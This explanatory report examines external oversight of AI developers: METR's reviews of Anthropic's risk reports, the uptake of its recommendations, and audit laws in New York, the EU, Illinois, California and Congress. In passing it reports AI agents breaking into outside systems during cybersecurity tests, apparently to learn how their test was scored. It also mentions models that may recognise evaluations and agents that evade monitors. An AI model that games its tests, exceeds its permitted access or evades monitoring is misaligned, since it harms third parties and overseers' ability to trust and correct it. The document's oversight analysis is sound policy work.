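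In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its risk report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

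In this case the question came first, then the mistaken answer, then the correction, and it is hard to see what besides the question would have prompted the correction at that moment. An external monitor could not have asked the question so precisely, because the answer depended on unpublished details of training. METR still relied heavily on Anthropic's honesty. It got permission to interview employees to check the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

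The other correction concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic wanted to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of modest improvements to the tools around it. Its older tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on the survey and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

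Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggests a more accurate summary, in which 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR removed this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

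A more serious problem remained in the survey, whose lowest answer, "unlikely", meant any chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests, and months of public use without credible reports of automated research, supported the conclusion.

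### What happened to the 21 recommendations

METR made eight recommendations to Anthropic in 2025, nine in March 2026 and four in May. Its later reviews do not go through the earlier recommendations and record what Anthropic did about each one. At least seven of them correspond to visible later events, including two about whether models can tell they are being tested.

| METR's recommendation | What happened | Link to METR |
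|---|---|---|
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning (2025) | Anthropic suggested steps for future models | METR's question exposed the problem |
| Gather and document more incidents (2025) | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions in 2026 | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident prompted the review |
| Measure how well monitoring works (2025) | Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on this | Unclear |
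| Test whether models recognise evaluations (2025 and March 2026) | Anthropic says it is working on more realistic tests | Unclear |
| Attack the review and monitoring systems to find weaknesses (March 2026) | A METR employee attacked some of them that month | Work began before METR published the advice |
| Track leading indicators of AI progress (May 2026) | Anthropic used such indicators in August | Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration |

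Only the recommendation on training pressure has both a response that METR recorded and a good causal link to METR's work, so the rate on a strict count is 5% (1 of 21). A generous count gives 33% (7 of 21), but it includes changes that would probably have happened anyway.

The simulated attacks show how hard it is to tell whether an outside recommendation led a developer to act. METR published the recommendation on 12 March, but the work must have started by 5 March, because METR announced on 26 March that one of its employees had spent three weeks on it. Anthropic may have agreed to the attacks after seeing METR's draft review on 25 February, or the two organisations may have planned them months earlier.

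The other 14 recommendations may have succeeded or failed without any public sign. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* recommends that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. It also recommends keeping some alignment tests out of any work to improve a model, because a model tuned to pass a test can pass it without being safer. METR's 2025 suggestions included filtering discussions of scheming strategies out of the training data. In May, METR asked for a larger staff survey with more neutral wording and an answer close to "very low".

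Four of the eight recommendations from 2025 were repeated in similar form in March: finding an upper limit to what models can do, testing the monitors, checking whether models recognise tests, and studying whether they can hide their reasoning. This suggests that Anthropic had not done enough on these subjects in the five months between the reviews. However, the March review covered a more capable model, so METR might reasonably have wanted stronger evidence.

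The May review is a poor test of whether Anthropic acted on METR's March review. Both reviews criticise the same survey of 16 employees, which Anthropic had carried out before METR first criticised it.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, was the company's first full chance to respond to all three reviews. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR had complained since 2025 that Anthropic overstated some of its evidence on this subject, so the change is in the direction METR wanted. But the report also covers newer models, and Anthropic might have raised the rating without any outside criticism.

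METR called models' ability to recognise tests a significant problem in both 2025 and March 2026, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic may not have got this view from METR, since many other researchers had the same worry and its own staff could have reached it themselves.

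A developer may also concede a criticism without changing its conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of the newsletter's objections in several places but leaves its conclusions unchanged. This is one critic's reading, but if it is right, a count of accepted criticisms would overstate their effect.

METR reviewed two sections of the report that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

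The review of the section on automated research was more contentious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was only just below two and that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

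METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after Anthropic's report. An external monitor with only the public version of the report could not have found the discrepancy, and anyone who relied on that version during those weeks could not have known about it.

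METR published a longer study of Anthropic's research on the same day. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In March, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted five passages of its own report, and METR said the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

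Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving competitors a guide to faster progress. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and new steps on safety and security.

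The argument about competitors is good because publishing the causes of the acceleration could increase the risk METR is worried about. Withholding them also means that only METR and Anthropic can judge the evidence. McCandlish answered METR and accepted some of its findings, but had so far only promised action.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in had already happened when METR investigated it, so OpenAI was under more pressure to act. METR, which takes no payment from developers, and Redwood Research had only six days on site.

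METR found in its 26 August report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) says the findings published by OpenAI, METR and Redwood show that the agents had coordinated as a "collective".

OpenAI announced its main response eight days before METR published its report, so the publication cannot have caused it. An earlier issue of X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The investigators may have told OpenAI something useful before then, but the company also had its own investigation, an angry victim and heavy press coverage to consider.

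The examination still had value because, without it, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failure. METR could also share what it had learned with others, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. Lawmakers who act on that testimony would be using METR's findings even if OpenAI had ignored them.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

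Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed because its initial review left out a set of test sessions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic engaged METR to investigate for eight weeks, with an extension possible if both sides agreed. METR was to have broad access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it.

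If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR does not seem to have published its findings by 23 November. The studies of research acceleration it published on 5 November are separate from this investigation. METR's list of updates contains no report on the incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face report, which METR did publish. The two sides may have extended the work, or METR may still have been writing its report or waiting for redactions.

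### Findings published without an agreement

External researchers can sometimes measure uptake better than METR can, because they can retest a public product whenever they like. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, and the programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

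Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results and also covers Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the original audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same measure, 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
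| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved a lot in little more than a year, while the two that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates in the range where the named companies had started. This is probably the best evidence in AI that publicly naming a company can lead it to fix a fault. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because both may also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies may also have been working on better versions already, or have paid special attention to the kind of photographs they knew the researchers would use.

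Responses to security flaws are easier to trace. In 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could have exposed a customer's confidential data. Microsoft fixed it before the researchers published their findings. The flaw has its own number in the public register of software vulnerabilities, where anyone can look up what was wrong and which company had to fix it. The register works less well for findings such as METR's, because a weak argument in a risk report is not a software bug.

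Journalists also act as external monitors. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident. It acknowledged the incident after the report, but Reuters had no right to inspect OpenAI's systems to check whether the company had prevented a repeat.

### Why nobody can compute an uptake rate for AI

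Calculating how often developers adopt evaluators' recommendations requires a list of those recommendations, and evaluators give many of them in private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company also received a private report, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in it. The full results of the simulated attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems are also private.

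The missing recommendations could change the result substantially. Suppose, hypothetically, that METR's private reports to Anthropic contain another 40 recommendations. If Anthropic acted on 30 of them, the generous rate of 33% would rise to 61%. If it acted on none, the rate would fall to 11%. Private recommendations may also differ from public ones. A company has good reason to fix a security hole quickly and keep quiet about it, and less reason to rush an expensive experiment that might show its model is dangerous.

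No one keeps a common register that numbers each recommendation and tracks it across reports. METR repeats some of its advice in new words, so readers may disagree about whether it has made one recommendation or two. Models also change faster than aircraft or prisons. If METR asks for a test of Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic runs a similar test on a model two versions later, someone has to decide whether that counts as following the recommendation.

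Companies also announce changes without saying who suggested them. They may not want to draw attention to a weakness, or may not know which of several critics persuaded their staff. Evaluators, by contrast, are tempted to overstate their influence, since donors like to hear that their money made a difference.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. In a 2025 summary about OpenAI's gpt-oss models, METR published its recommendations on one set of the company's safety experiments along with OpenAI's follow-up. Evaluators could do this routinely. When recommendations stay private, they could at least report how many they made and how many the company says it has carried out. Someone would still have to check the company's answers, which for most of these recommendations would require access inside the company again.

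## Laws and proposals for required audits of AI developers

The reported terms of METR's reviews did not require Anthropic to respond to the 21 recommendations or to commission another review. A law can require a developer both to undergo an audit and to respond to its findings, but few laws do so yet, and most still let the company choose and pay its auditor.

Two audit laws have been in force long enough to have a record. One covers hiring software in New York City, and the other covers large online platforms in the European Union.

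### Hiring software in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars an employer from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer or the tool's vendor picks and pays the auditor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and racial group, then divides each share by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on a low ratio.

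In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

The 373 employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For example, a score that a recruiter weighs equally with an interview may fall outside the law. Each employer judges whether its own tool is covered and does not have to publish its reasoning. An employer that posted no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance".

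The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside the companies knows. With 18 audits, the rate would be 10% if 180 employers used such tools and 90% if only 20 did.

The same discretion may have made the published results look better than a full set would. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

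The city could have asked employers directly, but its enforcement was weak. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### Annual audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives companies much less room to decide that they are exempt from audits. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must have an independent audit at least once a year.

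The platform hires and pays the auditor, and must give it access to data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to keep the client for ten years still has a reason to be lenient.

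The article's main strength is that it requires platforms to respond to the auditor's recommendations. An auditor whose opinion is not fully positive must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report that says, for each recommendation, how it will carry it out or why it will not and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full text and the reasons for the removals. A platform that breaches the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

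If an auditor recommends that a video platform test whether its feed shows self-harm videos to teenagers, the platform can refuse. But it must publish its reasons, and the next year's auditor can ask what the platform's alternative achieved.

The quality of the audits is harder to ensure by law, because many of the obligations are vague. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but doesn't specify how much the risks must be reduced. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but must use judgement to decide whether its measures against election manipulation are effective. A paid auditor may be tempted to assess the paperwork instead.

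Uptake is also hard to attribute to the audits. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The platforms published their first audits in late 2024, after the case had opened, so those audits cannot have prompted the fine. Implementation reports record what platforms promise to do, so measuring uptake would require checking each promise against the next year's audit. The published documents make this possible, but METR's recommendations are private and cannot be checked this way.

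### The EU code of practice for AI models

The EU's rules for advanced AI models are looser. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests.

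A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce. But a company offering little money or access might attract no applicants, so regulators would need to check what the company offered.

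The developer appoints the evaluator and sends any resulting report to the EU's AI Office, along with its own account of the model's risks. A developer that used no evaluator has to justify that choice. The code lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality obligations, but does not entitle them to a reply.

The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a developer's documents are insufficient. The developer then has no say over who examines the model. This power probably protects independence better than anything in the code, but it is meant for particular cases and doesn't guarantee that any given model gets an outside examination. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,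 whichever is higher.

### Illinois' annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law on the subject requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for audit requirements in both states, but the provisions did not survive.

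Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year after that, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer it covers to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the act's main safety section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of the kind of models the act covers.

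The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable ways to protect secrets, though they make it harder for an auditor to prove later what it saw, or to have a colleague check a doubtful conclusion.

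In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe its own methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or would break the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, whereas passages could be removed from the report on OpenAI's monitoring that summer without readers being told.

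The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It also does not specify whether the developer may comment on a draft. A contract could settle both points in the developer's favour.

State officials may see no more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for the auditor's report, the Act allows redactions in that copy too. Another section exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. If officials cannot insist on the full text, they will have trouble judging whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a violation.

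### What a finding leads to in Illinois

When the auditor finds a material deviation, it must include any recommendations for improving compliance, but the developer has no duty to answer them. For example, a developer's framework might promise a sabotage test before every internal release, and the auditor might find that the company skipped the test for two of five models. The attorney general could sue, because breaking the framework is a violation. If the auditor also suggested a better test, the company could ignore the suggestion.

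A company could also avoid the violation by promising less. If it writes in its framework that it will test models "where appropriate", an auditor will struggle to show that skipping two tests violated the framework. The Act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the risks of internal use and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. But it lets the developer set most of those thresholds and decide how good the safeguards must be.

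The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If a thorough audit took ten people a year, at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million. A company that considered only these costs would save $2 million in the first year by refusing the audit and paying the fine. But few companies would want to explain that in court, and the bad publicity would probably cost them more than the fine. The voluntary White House accord carries no fine.

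The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It does not list the outside auditor among these recipients, so an engineer who tells the auditor that her employer falsified a test may have to rely on other laws for protection. This seems an unfortunate omission after the dismissals at OpenAI. The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to employees who use it.

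### California's registered auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI developer to hire one.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in funding. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

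The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, but companies have one incentive to use it. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could make audits attractive to cautious companies, but it could also lead a company to look for the cheapest audit that would persuade a court.

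AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits whether a company's AI controls comply with California law will have to register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is stricter on conflicts of interest than the Illinois Act, because it forbids business as well as financial relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Under that wording, an auditor would find it hard to defend a large joint business with the company it audits. Auditors also cannot assess systems they helped to build.

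Protection against job offers is weaker. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor can therefore ask the company for a job within days of signing the report, and may have been thinking about it for months.

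Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish or respond to it. The report must list matters the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the auditor's access. The state can remove an auditor from the register for misconduct, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's existing rules.

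Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards required audits. This is plausible, because requiring audits is easier when a register of auditors already exists. For now, the state has rules for auditing, but neither law requires frontier developers to buy an audit.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the bill with the most ambitious test. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. A government-licensed verification organisation would judge both whether a company followed its own framework, as auditors do in Illinois, and whether the framework is good enough.

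Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that the verifying organisation would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if the developer follows it properly. A company could not pass just by following a weak framework. But the verifier would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two competent verifiers could disagree. If companies can choose between them, they will have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

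The bill addresses this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification and has campaigned for it, describes a competitive market in which verifiers are held accountable for real-world outcomes. This could work well for common failures, because the regulator would notice if five companies certified by one verifier leaked user data. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might go years without one and look as good as a careful verifier. Regulators would need to judge its work before anything went wrong, for example by having someone else repeat part of the assessment.

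Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the bill as written, a verifier could identify a serious problem long before the government had the power to order a repair.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

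The bill could add a federal audit but weaken state ones. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says the bill would create a uniform national standard for auditing and prevent a patchwork of state rules. If that means overriding Illinois law, the federal audit could replace the state one before any state audit has taken place. Illinois already lets developers follow a federal regime instead, but only if its audit requirements are at least as strict in substance.

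### Who still chooses the auditor

The terms compare as follows. The FRONTIER Act is missing because it is still a bill.

| | Chooses and pays | Access | Publication | Duty to answer recommendations | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Data on the tool's selections | Employer publishes a summary | No | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |
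| EU, Article 37 | Platform | Data, premises and answers | Platform publishes, with redactions | Yes, within a month | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Whatever the evaluation needs | Any report goes to the AI Office | No | Code is voluntary; fines under the AI Act |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Developer publishes, with redactions | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
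| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit | Depends on the contract | Report goes to the company | No | No audit required |

In every row, the monitored party chooses the auditor. A statute can require an audit without protecting any particular auditor from being replaced. If an Illinois auditor reports three violations in 2028, the developer must still hire an auditor for 2029, but it can let the first auditor's contract lapse at the end of the year and hire a different one.

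The ban on result-based fees still leaves developers a way to reward favorable audits. A developer could pay a flat $3 million fee and renew only friendly auditors, and every auditor would understand what it wants. In Gujarat's pollution audits, false reporting fell sharply only after researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and checked their work. None of the laws in the table requires any of these three measures.

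AI audits might turn out better than Gujarat's, because AI evaluators care about their reputations and some of them chose this work out of concern about the technology. But an annual audit requirement will also attract firms that see audits as a product to sell, and those firms may offer the lowest price.

### Four levels of assurance

Several proposals are meant to make audits more demanding. In their January 2026 report on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion, since some audits provide more certainty than others.

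| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | Best practice in early 2026; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements; looks at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
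| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of its agents' attempts to disable a safeguard. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and confirm the 95% figure, but accept the company's word that the monitor covers every agent. An AAL-2 auditor would look for unmonitored agents and ask who reads the alerts. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to rule out that the company had altered the logs or was running agents on undisclosed computers. Nobody yet knows how to do that at an acceptable cost, so the report recommends research and pilots for the top two levels.

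By this measure, METR's October agreement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since METR can search internal systems without relying on the company's answers. But six people may not be able to cover the whole company. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level, so auditors could comply with quite different amounts of checking, although their reports have to describe their methods.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Companies might advertise the level and leave out the finding.

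Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The researchers also urge work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. California's register is a modest step towards such oversight, since the state can remove auditors but has no programme for inspecting their work.

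An auditor's conclusions would also expire once their assumptions no longer hold, for example if the auditor approves a model in March and the company changes its safeguards in April. An annual report like the one in Illinois could be out of date for most of the year. The proposal therefore combines occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automated checks of things that change daily and extra reviews after incidents.

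The report includes authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business or influence from such a system, so someone with no stake in the market should help write the standards. The proposals may still be right, and several of them would constrain auditors.

### Compliance reviews against a company's own rules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review, which would check only whether a company is following its published safety framework. Illinois later adopted a similar audit. Under the paper's proposal, companies could also commission the review voluntarily.

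The paper covers six choices: who does the review, what the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect decisions about models, and when the review takes place. For each, it compares several options and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version. A company could start with the minimalist version of all six, or choose a more ambitious version for what the reviewer sees and a minimalist one for what the public learns.

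The last two choices, when the review takes place and whether the company must act on its findings, affect how useful the review is. If a review takes place every December and the company releases a model in February, the reviewer may not find a skipped test until millions of people have been using the model for ten months. A review before release could catch the problem in time, but the company would be under pressure to launch, and the reviewer would know that every extra week cost money. The company might also treat the finding as advice. Requiring it to resolve serious breaches before release would give the reviewer real influence, but would also give the company a stronger incentive to choose a reviewer who was unlikely to find any.

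Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also list risks, including leaks of sensitive information, extra cost and damage to the company's reputation. The risk to reputation is partly what makes reviews useful, because without it a company would probably have little reason to try to avoid a damning review.

A compliance review is cheaper than an audit of everything a company does, and the company cannot complain that the reviewer invented the standard. But such a review will make a company with a strict framework and two lapses look worse than one with a weak framework and no lapses. Reviewers could reduce this problem by describing how demanding the framework is, even if they do not grade it.

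### The case for government auditors

Governments could audit AI developers themselves instead of letting the companies choose their auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft airworthiness, nuclear plant cybersecurity and public companies' accounts. Governments tended to take more control where failures could hurt many people, where claims were expensive to verify and where auditors needed sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries that a few companies dominate.

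Advanced AI seems to fit this description fairly well. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under government oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run simpler tests that only send questions to a model. This division makes sense because staff with security clearances can examine a model's knowledge of biological weapons, while an accounting firm can check whether a safety committee met.

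The evidence for this is descriptive. The study shows how governments have arranged audits elsewhere, and assumes, but does not measure, that arrangements work better when they match an industry's conditions. A government can also have its own reasons to be lenient, for instance if its armed forces use a company's models or it wants the company to beat a foreign rival.

As a middle course, a regulator could appoint private auditors. Auditors would then compete to please the regulator rather than the company they audit, which Stein and colleagues suggest would reward quality instead of leniency. They add that many publicly appointed auditors nonetheless have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work. A regulator could bar those firms if enough others remained.

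### Cost, capacity and box-ticking

Public bodies may not find enough people to audit advanced AI. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of staff for this work, although they call the figure a rough first approximation. Government pay and hiring rules would make it hard to recruit these staff from the companies they would audit.

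Private auditors face a similar shortage. The work of Apollo's team at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months on four claims. If ten developers each needed that much work every year, 20 full-time experts could do it. An audit of a whole safety framework might easily take five times as long, and the ten developers would then need 100 experts. Auditors had about a year and a half to prepare when Illinois enacted its law. They could train people in that time, but the quickest way to meet the demand would be to hire generalists and give them a checklist.

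Brundage and colleagues name box-ticking as one of the main dangers in auditing. A checklist can confirm that a company has a document called "incident response plan", but it takes an expert to see that the plan relies on a monitor that agents have learned to evade. Checklists are still useful, since many accidents happen because someone skipped a basic step, and a company that cannot produce the plan probably has more serious problems. They become harmful when they use up the experts' time or reassure people about something nobody has examined.

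Requiring better records would let experts check more in the same time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but objects that it does not require contemporaneous records, which a company makes as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December could use such records to see that a manager approved a release at 4 p.m. one day in June and that the test results arrived the next morning, instead of reconstructing the decision from people's memories and documents that the company may have written afterwards. Keeping these records costs a company little compared with training a model, and they would be as useful to a government inspector as to an auditor the company chose.
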